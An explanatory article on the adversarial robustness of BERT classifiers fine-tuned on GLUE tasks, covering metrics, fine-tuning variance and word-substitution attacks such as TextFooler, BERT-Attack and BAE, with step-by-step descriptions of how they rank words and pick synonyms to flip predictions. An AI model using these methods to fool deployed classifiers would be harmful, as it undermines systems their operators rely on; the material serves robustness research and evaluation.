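# Adversarial robustness of BERT fine-tuned on GLUE tasks

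## BERT, the GLUE tasks and adversarial examples

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. The released model turns text into vectors of numbers but does not classify it. To make a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the model, which means training all of it further on labelled examples of one task, such as sentences from film reviews marked positive or negative. Researchers commonly score these classifiers on GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of nine English tasks also released in 2018.

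A GLUE score measures the classifier's performance on unaltered text. Replacing a word with a near-synonym, or misspelling one, can turn a correct prediction into an error even though any human reader would still give the same answer. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's predictions stay correct under changes chosen to cause errors. An attacker can also tamper with the pretrained model or the training data so that the finished classifier misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears in the text.

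BERT is old for its field, and large generative models have taken over much language work, but it still has a niche. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still recommends encoder-only models, the family BERT made popular, for tasks with a bounded input and a label as output. Cost is a large part of the reason. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares BERT and two of its close relatives with prompted large language models on four datasets, and finds that the fine-tuned encoders are the better choice when cost and latency are considered alongside accuracy. This advantage depends on having labelled training data. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that GPT-type models can match or approach a fine-tuned encoder when such data are scarce.

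### From text to label

BERT first uses a procedure called WordPiece to split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. WordPiece breaks words missing from the vocabulary into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues the word before it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, put a special classification token, CLS, in front of every input. BERT then represents each token as the sum of three learned vectors, which encode which token it is, its position in the sequence and whether it belongs to the first or second text.

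These vectors pass through a stack of Transformer layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens, to its left and to its right. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters; BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. Pretraining on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia sets the parameters' starting values, as the model learns to fill in hidden tokens and to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text.

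For classification only one of the output vectors matters, the final vector of the CLS token. Call it C, and let K be the number of possible labels. The added layer is a table of weights W with one row per label, and the label probabilities are

p = softmax(CWᵀ).

The product CWᵀ gives one score per label. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that sum to one. If the scores for "positive" and "negative" are 2.0 and 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.18, and the model predicts "positive". Every token in the input can influence C through self-attention, so editing a single word can change both scores. To flip the prediction, an attack only has to make the "negative" score higher than the "positive" score.

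For a task with two labels, BERT-base needs only 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights, but fine-tuning adjusts all 110 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues went through the training data three times for each GLUE task and picked the learning rate (the size of the training steps) on the development set, a labelled portion held out from training. BERT-large sometimes trained unstably on small datasets, so they restarted it several times and kept the best run. Two models fine-tuned on the same small task can therefore differ noticeably even before an adversarial attack. The recipe has hardly changed since. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) describes a BERT-base classifier with the same linear layer on the CLS vector, also trained for three passes over the data.

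BERT takes a single sentence as a sequence made up of the CLS token, the sentence and a separator token. For a pair, the second text and another separator follow in the same sequence. Self-attention links the words of the two texts from the first layer on, so a change to either text can alter how the model represents both.

### The tasks

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) assembled the suite from existing datasets. Most of the evidence on robustness below concerns four of them: MRPC (the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus), CoLA (the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability), SST-2 (the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and QNLI (Question Natural Language Inference). The table gives the set sizes of the official files, as listed in the dataset card *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. The label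 balance for CoLA comes from *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), which introduced the corpus.

| Task | Question | Source of the text | Training set | Development set | Label balance | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | Do the two sentences mean the same? | Online news | 3,668 | 408 | 68% equivalent | Accuracy and F1 |
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | Books and articles on linguistics | 8,551 | 1,043 | 70.5% acceptable (whole corpus) | Matthews correlation coefficient |
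| SST-2 | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Film reviews | 67,349 | 872 | Described as balanced | Accuracy |
| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | Wikipedia, with questions by annotators | 104,743 | 5,463 | Described as balanced | Accuracy |

For the "equivalent" label, F1 combines the share of pairs marked equivalent that really are equivalent with the share of truly equivalent pairs that the model finds. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions unrelated to the labels, even when the classes are imbalanced. The description of SST-2 and QNLI as "balanced" is based on a general remark by Wang, Singh and colleagues that tasks have balanced classes unless they mention otherwise; they give no exact shares.

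The MRPC training set contains the sentence "Amrozi accused his brother, whom he called 'the witness', of deliberately distorting his evidence." The sentence paired with it moves the phrase about the witness to the front and makes the same accusation, and the pair is labeled "equivalent". Word overlap alone would strongly suggest that label.

CoLA's sentences are mostly examples that linguists constructed to make a point about grammar. "They can sing" is acceptable, but "many evidence was provided" is not. Warstadt and colleagues took 527 of the development set's sentences from the same 17 publications as the training data and the other 516 from six different publications.

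One SST-2 training example, labeled negative, is "hide new secretions from the parental units". It is a fragment of a review, so a reader must judge its sentiment almost entirely from the word choice.

A QNLI example pairs the question "When did the third Digimon series begin?" with a sentence about the darker tone of that series. The sentence gives no date, so the correct label is that it does not contain the answer. The files code this label as 1, whereas in MRPC a 1 means that the sentences match. Wang, Singh and colleagues built the task by pairing each question with the sentences of a Wikipedia paragraph and removing pairs that shared few words, so that shared vocabulary would be a less reliable clue. They also replaced an early release that allowed an easier solution. Devlin and colleagues list 108,000 training pairs for QNLI, more than the current files hold, and probably used that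 early release, in which case their QNLI score is not strictly comparable with later ones.

Robustness studies often use three more GLUE tasks. In RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), which has only 2,490 training pairs, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In QQP (Quora Question Pairs), which has 363,846 training pairs, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. In MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which has 392,702 training pairs, it decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

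GLUE scores test predictions through its website, so researchers who need the labels to run their attacks can use the development sets instead. These sets are small. In MRPC, one pair accounts for a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy, so a one-point difference between two attacks represents about four pairs.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let f(x) be the label that the model gives to a text x, and c(x) the label that people would give it. Let S(x) be the permitted set: all the altered versions of x that the rules of the attack allow. Take a text that the model classifies correctly, so that f(x) = c(x). An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if

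x′ ∈ S(x), c(x′) = c(x) and f(x′) ≠ c(x).

The altered text must stay within the rules and keep its true label, and the model must now misclassify it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives much the same definition in words in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which classes making such examples under "evasion attacks". It distinguishes attacks that aim for a particular wrong label from attacks that accept any wrong label. The two kinds are equivalent on MRPC, CoLA, SST-2 and QNLI, because each example has only one wrong label.

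The condition on the true label is the main difficulty. If an attacker changes "a good film" to "a bad film" and the prediction changes from positive to negative, the new prediction is correct. An attack program cannot look up c(x′) because nobody has labelled the new text, so it has to rely on a substitute, such as a similarity score between the old and new wording, or on human readers. On CoLA, even a tiny edit can change the true label by making a grammatical sentence ungrammatical.

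Adversarial examples became prominent in work on images, and the idea has to be adapted for text. With an image, an attacker can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest, and shift thousands of pixels along it by amounts too small for a viewer to notice. Words are discrete, so they cannot be changed this gradually. A small step away from the vector for "good" usually lands on a point that corresponds to no token. An attacker can still use the gradient to find promising replacements, but has to choose real words or characters.

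A word-substitution attack searches over combinations of replacements, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of words changed. In a 20-word sentence with 50 candidate replacements for each word, there are 1,140 ways to choose three positions and 125,000 ways to fill them, which gives 142.5 million altered sentences. Practical attacks avoid trying them all, often by first estimating which words matter most to the prediction and changing those.

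Edits to text are also visible. Readers notice "fo01ish" in place of "foolish", though they still understand it. With images, we can roughly assume that a change too small to see leaves the correct label the same. Because text edits are visible, we instead have to check that they preserve the meaning, which is much harder to measure than distance between pixels.

Attack studies therefore set a perturbation budget, a limit on how much of the text may change. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of adversarial examples for five GLUE tasks, and discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words altered. This limit allows three changes in a 20-word sentence, one in the seven-word SST-2 fragment above, and none in a four-word sentence. Counting changed words means little when a whole sentence is paraphrased, so for paraphrases they kept the versions that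 an automatic similarity measure ranked closest to the original. Both kinds of budget limit the size of an edit but cannot guarantee that it preserves the meaning, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and still fit almost any word limit.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits texts and sees only the model's outputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker also uses the model's weights and gradients. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It justifies this strong assumption as a way to test the system against the worst case.

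Black-box attackers differ in how much of the model's output they see. An attacker who receives probabilities can see that an edit lowers the score of the correct label from 0.82 to 0.70, keep that edit and look for another. One who receives only the label can't tell that the same edit helped, because the prediction is still "positive". The main practical constraint is the number of queries. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000, though this figure is not specific to text.

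An attacker can also build adversarial examples without querying the target, by using a surrogate model to which the attacker has full access, and then try them on the target. An example that works on a model it was not built against is said to transfer. Fine-tuned BERT is unusually exposed to this approach because Devlin and colleagues published the pretrained weights and the GLUE training data are also public, so anyone can fine-tune a close copy of a GLUE classifier. A company that fine-tunes BERT on private data reveals less, but an attacker who guesses the base model can still start from the same pretrained weights.

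Researchers only partly understand why adversarial examples transfer between models. One explanation in the work that NIST reviews is that models trained for the same task learn decision boundaries, the dividing lines between labels, that partly coincide. According to the same review, the target model's own vulnerability and the surrogate model's complexity both affect how well an attack transfers.

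Transfer can also be used to filter examples for a benchmark. Wang, Xu and colleagues generated examples against three surrogates: BERT, RoBERTa (a model with BERT's architecture and a longer, better-tuned pretraining) and a combination of several RoBERTa models. They kept an example only if it also caused errors in the two surrogates it was not built against. This favours weaknesses that the models share over quirks of one training run. Because another fine-tuned BERT has already got these examples wrong, a fine-tuned BERT's score on them does not measure how often a new attack would succeed.

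## How clean accuracy sets the baseline

An attack can only break predictions that were already correct, so every measure of robustness depends on clean accuracy, the accuracy on the unaltered evaluation set. Clean accuracy means little without the majority-class score, the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. On MRPC, that score is 68%, because 68% of the pairs are paraphrases.

### Scores on unaltered text

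Devlin and colleagues submitted one set of predictions each from BERT-base and BERT-large to the GLUE website. The table shows the two models' test scores beside the majority-class scores. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports a majority-class score of 51% for SST-2, and *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) reports 50% for QNLI. The majority-class score for MRPC follows from the 68% share of paraphrases.

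| Task | Metric | Majority class | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | F1 × 100 | 81 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| CoLA | MCC × 100 | 0 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| SST-2 | Accuracy (%) | 51 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| QNLI | Accuracy (%) | 50 | 90.5 | 92.7 |

All three metrics come from four counts. On MRPC, true positives (TP) are paraphrases that the model recognises and false negatives (FN) are paraphrases that it misses. True negatives (TN) are other pairs that it correctly rejects, and false positives (FP) are other pairs that it wrongly accepts. Then

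accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose that 68 of 100 pairs are paraphrases, and that a model recognises 61 of them and rejects 25 of the other 32. Its accuracy is 86%, its F1 is 0.90 and its MCC is 0.68. A program that always answers "equivalent" has an accuracy of 68% and an F1 of 0.81. Its MCC works out to zero divided by zero, which counts as 0 by convention.

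F1 ignores true negatives, so a model that labels every MRPC pair "equivalent" still scores well, which can make an attack look less harmful. BERT-base reached 86.7% accuracy on the MRPC development set in tests by Devlin and colleagues, close to that of the invented model above. If an attack made the invented model answer "equivalent" every time, the model could no longer tell paraphrases from other pairs, but its accuracy would fall by 18 points and its F1 by only 9.

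### From attack success to after-attack accuracy

Attack studies on GLUE use the development sets because the test labels are hidden. For four of the nine tasks, including CoLA, Wang, Singh and colleagues used test labels that nobody had published. The GLUE website scores a whole file of predictions at a time, so an attack cannot use those scores to search for an edit that makes the model get a particular sentence wrong.

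Let n be the number of examples in the evaluation set and k the number that the model classifies correctly, so that clean accuracy is k/n. The attack works on those k examples and turns s of them into errors. Its success rate is s/k, and k − s examples are still correct afterwards. Therefore

after-attack accuracy = (k − s)/n = (k/n) × (1 − s/k)

= clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Suppose two models are each tested on 1,000 examples, and an attack succeeds on 40% of the examples each model originally answers correctly. Model A starts with 900 correct answers, loses 360 and ends at 54% accuracy. Model B starts with 750, loses 300 and ends at 45%. Both models resist the attack equally well, so the nine-point gap comes entirely from their clean accuracy. Two models can also end with the same accuracy even though one resists better. If the attack succeeded against B only 28% of the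 time, B would also end at 54%.

The calculation leaves out the n − k examples that the model already gets wrong, because they have no correct prediction for the attack to break. Counting these existing errors as successes would give Model B a 25% attack success rate even if the attack changed nothing.

After-attack accuracy should also be compared with the majority-class score, which a model gets by always predicting the most common label. An accuracy of 54% is three points above that score on SST-2 but 14 points below it on MRPC. Accuracy can fall below both the majority-class score and 50%, because an attack chooses its edits to cause errors and can in principle reduce accuracy to zero.

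The conversion works only for accuracy. F1 and MCC depend on which label the new errors fall under, so researchers have to recompute them from the four confusion-matrix counts. The formula also treats every changed prediction as an error, so it overstates the damage when an edit changes the correct label.

### Sampling error

A development set is a sample of a task's possible sentences, so a different sample would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p measured on n examples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side covers the true value about 95% of the time. The table gives this margin for 90% accuracy, which is typical on clean text, and for 50%, to which accuracy might fall under attack.

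| Task | Development examples | Margin at 90% accuracy | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 408 | ±2.9 points | ±4.9 points |
| CoLA | 1,043 | ±1.8 points | ±3.0 points |
| SST-2 | 872 | ±2.0 points | ±3.3 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | ±0.8 points | ±1.3 points |

The counts come from the official files. Dodge and colleagues give 409 for MRPC and 873 for SST-2, probably because they counted each file's header line. The CoLA margins apply to accuracy. The margin for MCC has no equally simple formula, but a researcher can estimate it by drawing many random sets of 1,043 sentences from the development set, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score varies.

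Uncertainty is greatest when accuracy is near 50%, so scores after an attack tend to be less precise than clean scores. On MRPC, an after-attack accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true value from about 45% to 55%.

Two attacks on the same model and the same examples are easier to compare than these margins suggest, because only the examples on which their results differ matter. Suppose that on MRPC one attack alone breaks 14 pairs and the other alone breaks 6. The difference is 8 pairs, or 2.0 points. With b and c for the two counts, its standard error is

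√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which comes to 1.1 points here. If each attack had used its own separate set of 408 pairs, the standard error near 50% accuracy would have been 3.5 points. Even with the smaller error, a two-point lead on MRPC is not quite enough to rule out chance.

### The same recipe with different seeds

Besides sampling error, which comes from the choice of examples, fine-tuning itself adds variation because it starts with random weights in the added layer and goes through the training data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so changing it produces a different classifier from the same training procedure.

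Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times to measure how much scores vary with the added layer's initial weights and the order of the training data. On each of MRPC, RTE and CoLA, they combined 25 sets of initial weights with 25 data orders, for 625 runs per task. On SST-2 they used 15 of each. Nothing else changed between runs, and the added layer holds only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. The standard deviation across runs was 6.1 points on MRPC (for the average of accuracy and F1), 6.9 points of accuracy on RTE and 0.10 MCC on CoLA. On SST-2, which has a far larger training set, it was under 0.3 points. The initial weights and the data order contributed about equally to the variation.

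Much of the spread on the small tasks came from runs that failed partway through training and ended near the majority-class score. Luck also contributed to the high scores. The best CoLA run reached an MCC of 0.676, while two earlier studies of the same model reported 0.606 and 0.621. The best of several hundred runs tends to be one that happened to suit the development examples, so part of such a gain would probably disappear on new text.

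Mosbach and colleagues traced the failed runs to the training procedure. In a failed run the gradients in the lower layers of BERT shrank almost to nothing, and the training error stayed where guessing would put it. One cause was a missing correction in the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. The standard version of that algorithm, Adam, multiplies the size of step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ),

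which makes the first step about a third of its nominal size and the tenth about 15%. The original BERT recipe omitted this factor and so took much larger steps at the start. Mosbach and colleagues restored it, kept the learning rate small and trained for 20 passes over the data where the usual recipe has three. The table compares the two recipes for BERT-large over 25 seeds each.

| Task and metric | Usual recipe: mean (standard deviation) | Usual recipe: best run | Revised recipe: mean (standard deviation) | Revised recipe: best run |
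|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, F1 × 100 | 84.0 (3.9) | 91.2 | 90.3 (0.8) | 91.7 |
| CoLA, MCC × 100 | 45.6 (25.6) | 64.6 | 62.1 (1.8) | 65.3 |
| RTE, accuracy (%) | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.5 | 67.3 (2.7) | 71.1 |

On MRPC and CoLA, the best runs hardly improved but the average scores rose a great deal, as one would expect if the revision mainly prevents failed runs.

Researchers had usually attributed the instability to small datasets. To test this explanation, Mosbach and colleagues cut the MRPC, CoLA and QNLI training sets to 1,000 examples each. With three passes over the reduced data, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full data, no run failed on MRPC or QNLI and only one failed on CoLA. Average scores still dropped, so the extra data did help, but the additional training steps kept runs from failing.

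These failures mainly affect BERT-large. Mosbach and colleagues found BERT-base stable, as earlier studies had. After the fix, runs with almost the same training error still differ on the development set, though the variation is milder. Models with equal accuracy can also differ, because two classifiers that are each 90% accurate may disagree on up to 20% of the examples. If an attack study fine-tunes only one model per task, readers cannot tell how much of the result applies to BERT in general and how much is specific to that run.

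A robustness score on its own can also be misleading when a training run fails. A classifier that always answers "equivalent" gets 68% accuracy on MRPC, and because no edit to the text can change its answer, the attack success rate against it is zero.

### The robustness ratio

This problem affects one of the broader comparisons of fine-tuned models. *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023), also circulated as *Insights into BERT's Robustness*, compared BERT-base with GPT-2 and T5 on the GLUE tasks. GPT-2 processes text only from left to right and was built to continue it, while T5 pairs an encoder like BERT's with a second network that generates the answer. The researchers used ready-made BERT classifiers from Hugging Face but fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves.

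They altered the text in eight ways. Four of these removed either all the nouns, all the verbs, the first word or the last word. The others swapped words around, added irrelevant words amounting to 10% of the text, replaced characters with a probability of 0.10, or switched the gender of words such as "him". In one of their examples, replacing "delivers" with "delivxrs" in the SST-2 sentence "collateral damage finally delivers the goods for schwarzenegger fans" changes BERT's prediction from positive to negative.

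One definition of robustness is 1 − (m_c − m_p)/m_c, where m_c is the score on clean text and m_p the score on altered text. This simplifies to m_p/m_c, the robustness ratio. A ratio of 0.84 means the model kept 84% of its clean score.

The ratio differs from one minus the attack success rate, because these edits apply to every example, including those the model had wrong. On a two-label task, any wrong answer that changes becomes a right one. Let A be clean accuracy, S the share of right answers that the edits break and R the share of wrong answers that they happen to correct. Then

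robustness ratio = (1 − S) + R(1 − A)/A.

The second term is why a ratio can exceed 1. It also grows as clean accuracy falls, so lucky corrections raise a weak model's ratio more than a strong model's.

The edits are random, not chosen to do the most harm, so they test tolerance of damaged text more than resistance to an adversary. An attacker who tried many character changes and kept the most harmful would do at least as much damage as one random change. Some edits also fail to preserve the label, since a sentence without its nouns may no longer answer a question or express a view. But random editing requires no labels, so a study of this kind can use GLUE's test sets, and Neerudu and colleagues report their classification scores on test data.

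In the table each cell gives the ratios for BERT, GPT-2 and T5 in that order, and the top row gives their clean accuracy.

| Change to the text | MRPC | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 0.831 / 0.721 / 0.859 | 0.935 / 0.913 / 0.936 | 0.908 / 0.871 / 0.917 |
| Drop nouns | 0.94 / 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.87 / 0.82 |
| Drop verbs | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.94 / 0.94 |
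| Drop first word | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Drop last word | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Swap words | 0.99 / 1.01 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Add words | 0.93 / 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Change characters | 0.43 / 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.77 |
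| Switch gender | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.01 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

Changing characters did the most harm on all three tasks. The models differed most on MRPC, where BERT kept 43% of its accuracy and GPT-2 kept 97%. Neerudu and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-2 is significantly better than BERT and T5 on the task, and ranked it the most robust of the three models overall.

GPT-2's clean accuracy on MRPC, however, was 72.1%, only four points above the 68% it would have scored by always answering "equivalent". Even if the character changes had wiped out everything it had learned about paraphrases and left it giving that constant answer, its ratio would still have been 0.94. Its actual ratio of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 70%, so it lost roughly half of its small lead over the constant answer.

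BERT's higher clean accuracy does not explain its result, although it left more room for a drop. If BERT had always answered "equivalent", the majority class, its ratio would have been 0.82. Its actual ratio of 0.43 means an accuracy of about 36%, well below the majority-class score and below random guessing. Always answering "not equivalent" would score 32%.

The likeliest reading is that BERT called nearly every damaged pair "not equivalent". If it gave its answers without regard to the true label and said "equivalent" for a share q of the pairs, its accuracy would be

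0.68q + 0.32(1 − q) = 0.32 + 0.36q,

and an accuracy of 36% would put q at about 10%. This is an inference from the totals, and confirming it would take a count of the errors under each label, which the paper does not give. There is a plausible mechanism. Most MRPC paraphrases share many words, and random changes to both sentences spoil different words in each. WordPiece then splits the misspelled words into unrelated fragments, and two sentences that used to match no longer do.

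If that is right, BERT would have kept rejecting pairs that are not paraphrases while missing nearly all of those that are. The ratio shows that BERT lost 57% of its accuracy, but not whether its errors were one-sided.

WNLI, a GLUE task about what a pronoun refers to, is the extreme case. BERT's scores there match those of a classifier that always gives the majority answer. Its clean accuracy was 65.1%, equal to the majority-class score that Wang, Singh and colleagues report for the test set, and its robustness ratio was 1.00 under all eight changes.

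A separate measurement by Neerudu and colleagues supports this. They compared each model's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning using centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when a layer arranges the sentences in the same pattern in both versions and 0 when the patterns have nothing in common. Fine-tuning generally changed the later layers more than the early ones. It changed BERT and GPT-2 least on RTE and WNLI, the tasks on which both had their lowest clean accuracy, so the models seem to have learned little from these tasks that damaged text could disrupt.

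The ratios are more informative where all three models start well above the majority-class score. On SST-2 and QNLI, the models lose nearly the same share of their accuracy to character changes, and GPT-2 has no consistent advantage. On QQP, the question-matching task, GPT-2 does have an advantage over BERT. Their clean accuracies are close, at 87.7% and 88.8%, and both are far above the 63% that a constant answer would score. After the character changes, GPT-2 kept about 83% accuracy and BERT about 78%. T5 did as well as GPT-2, so the result is better evidence of a weakness in this BERT classifier than of a special strength in GPT-2.

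## Word-substitution attacks and whether they keep the meaning

Neerudu and colleagues tested random edits. A word-substitution attack instead searches for the near-synonyms that do the most damage to one prediction. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known attack of this kind. It is a black-box attack that relies on the model's label probabilities.

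### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler first finds out which words the prediction depends on. It deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier with the remaining text. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖wᵢ be the text without its i-th word. If the shortened text still gets the label Y, the word's importance is the drop in probability:

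I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ).

If the deletion changes the prediction to another label Z, the score also includes the rise in Z's probability:

I(wᵢ) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)] + [F_Z(X∖wᵢ) − F_Z(X)].

On a task with two labels, label Z gains exactly the probability that label Y loses, so the second formula gives twice the drop in Y's probability. A word whose deletion flips an SST-2 prediction therefore moves sharply up the ranking.

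The attack skips stop words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to break the grammar, and works through the remaining words in order of importance, starting with the most important. For each word, it looks up at most 50 neighbours in a table of word vectors, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Jin and colleagues report a minimum similarity of 0.7, though later studies of the attack list 0.5. The attack then removes candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word, such as nouns offered in place of a verb.

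TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector. It drops candidates that fall below a similarity threshold and queries the classifier with the others. If any of them flip the prediction, the attack returns the most similar of those and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability most and goes on to the next word. The search is greedy, meaning it never undoes an earlier choice.

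*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from MR, a set of sentences from film reviews. MR is not a GLUE task, but SST-2 draws on the same collection of reviews. A fine-tuned BERT classifies "Great character interaction" as positive. When TextFooler changes the phrase to "Gargantuan character interaction", BERT classifies it as negative.

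The probabilities below are invented because the published example gives none. Suppose BERT gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the full text, 0.90 without "character", 0.85 without "interaction" and 0.40 without "great". The first two deletions score 0.05 and 0.10. The third flips the prediction, so its score adds the 0.55 rise in "negative" to the 0.55 fall in "positive", giving 1.10, and TextFooler starts with "great". "Gargantuan" is a plausible neighbour because "great" can also mean large, and it passes the part-of-speech check because it is also an adjective. The attack ends once this substitution flips the prediction. The new word describes size instead of quality, though some readers would still take the sentence as praise.

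The ranking accounts for most of the attack's strength. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead, keeping the share of changed words the same, BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the full attack. Removing the sentence-similarity check made much less difference, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%. The check evidently blocked few of the substitutions needed to fool BERT.

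### Candidates from a masked language model

TextFooler looks up a word's neighbours regardless of the surrounding sentence. Two attacks from 2020 instead take their candidate replacements from pretrained BERT, which learned to predict hidden words from their context.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by how far the correct label's logit falls when each is replaced with BERT's mask token. It then gives pretrained BERT the unmasked sentence and takes the words to which BERT assigns the highest probability at each position as candidate substitutes. Li, Ma and colleagues leave the words visible because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT would have no grounds for preferring "cat" to "dog". This also lets a single pass through BERT supply candidates for every position. Where WordPiece has split a word into fragments, the attack tries combinations of fragments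 and keeps those that are most probable under BERT. It filters out stop words and, on sentiment tasks, antonyms, but does not check part of speech.

BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), by contrast, masks the word and takes BERT's 50 best guesses for the gap. It removes guesses with a different part of speech and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. It too filters out antonyms on sentiment tasks. BAE can also insert a new word next to an existing one. BAE-R, the only pure substitution attack of its four versions, just replaces words, while BAE-I only inserts them, BAE-R/I does either at each position, and BAE-R+I does both.

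### Greedy search and its alternatives

An attack consists of rules about which substitutions are acceptable and a method for searching among them. One alternative to greedy search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, combines parts of the most damaging ones and adds new random substitutions. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population, but moves each text towards the best version found so far for that text and the best found across the population. Both methods can find substitutions that do little harm individually but are damaging in combination.

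Jin and colleagues reported that their attack, TextFooler, which uses greedy search, had higher success rates than an earlier genetic attack. Morris and colleagues compared the two search methods under the same rules, against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences. With TextFooler's rules, greedy search succeeded 91.1% of the time and the genetic algorithm 95.0%. With much stricter rules, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic algorithm was slightly better in both cases, so TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser rules, which affected the success rate far more than the choice of search method did.

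The genetic algorithm's extra success requires many more queries. Under TextFooler's rules, the greedy search made 77 queries per text and the genetic algorithm made 3,226. Under the strict rules, they made 27 and 4,432.

### Reported results on BERT

Jin et al. and Li et al. both attacked BERT-base on 1,000 test examples per dataset. In each table cell, the first figure is for TextFooler and the second is for BERT-Attack. On the two inference datasets, the attacks alter only the second sentence of each pair.

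| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched (inference) | 85.1 / 85.1 | 9.6 / 7.9 | 15.2 / 8.8 | 78 / 19 |
| SNLI (inference) | 89.4 / 89.4 | 4.0 / 7.4 | 18.5 / 12.4 | 60 / 16 |
| MR (film review sentences) | 86.0 / – | 11.5 / – | 16.7 / – | 166 / – |
| Yelp (reviews) | 97.0 / 95.6 | 6.6 / 5.1 | 13.9 / 4.1 | 827 / 273 |
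| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.9 / 90.9 | 13.6 / 11.4 | 6.1 / 4.4 | 1,134 / 454 |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.2 / 94.2 | 12.5 / 10.6 | 22.0 / 15.4 | 357 / 213 |
| Fake News (real or fake) | 97.8 / 97.8 | 19.3 / 15.5 | 11.7 / 1.1 | 4,403 / 1,558 |

MNLI is the only GLUE task among these results. There are none for SST-2, MRPC, QNLI or CoLA, though MR is the closest substitute for SST-2. MNLI's "matched" test sentences come from the same kinds of text as its training data. On the mismatched set, which draws on other kinds, BERT's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 8.3% under TextFooler and to 7.0% under BERT-Attack.

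The sentences that the attacks alter in MNLI average 11 words, so the 8.8% of words that BERT-Attack changes amounts to about one word per sentence. It needs so few changes partly because its looser rules let it substitute almost any word that fits the sentence. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, list its minimum sentence similarity as only 0.2, compared with about 0.88 for TextFooler.

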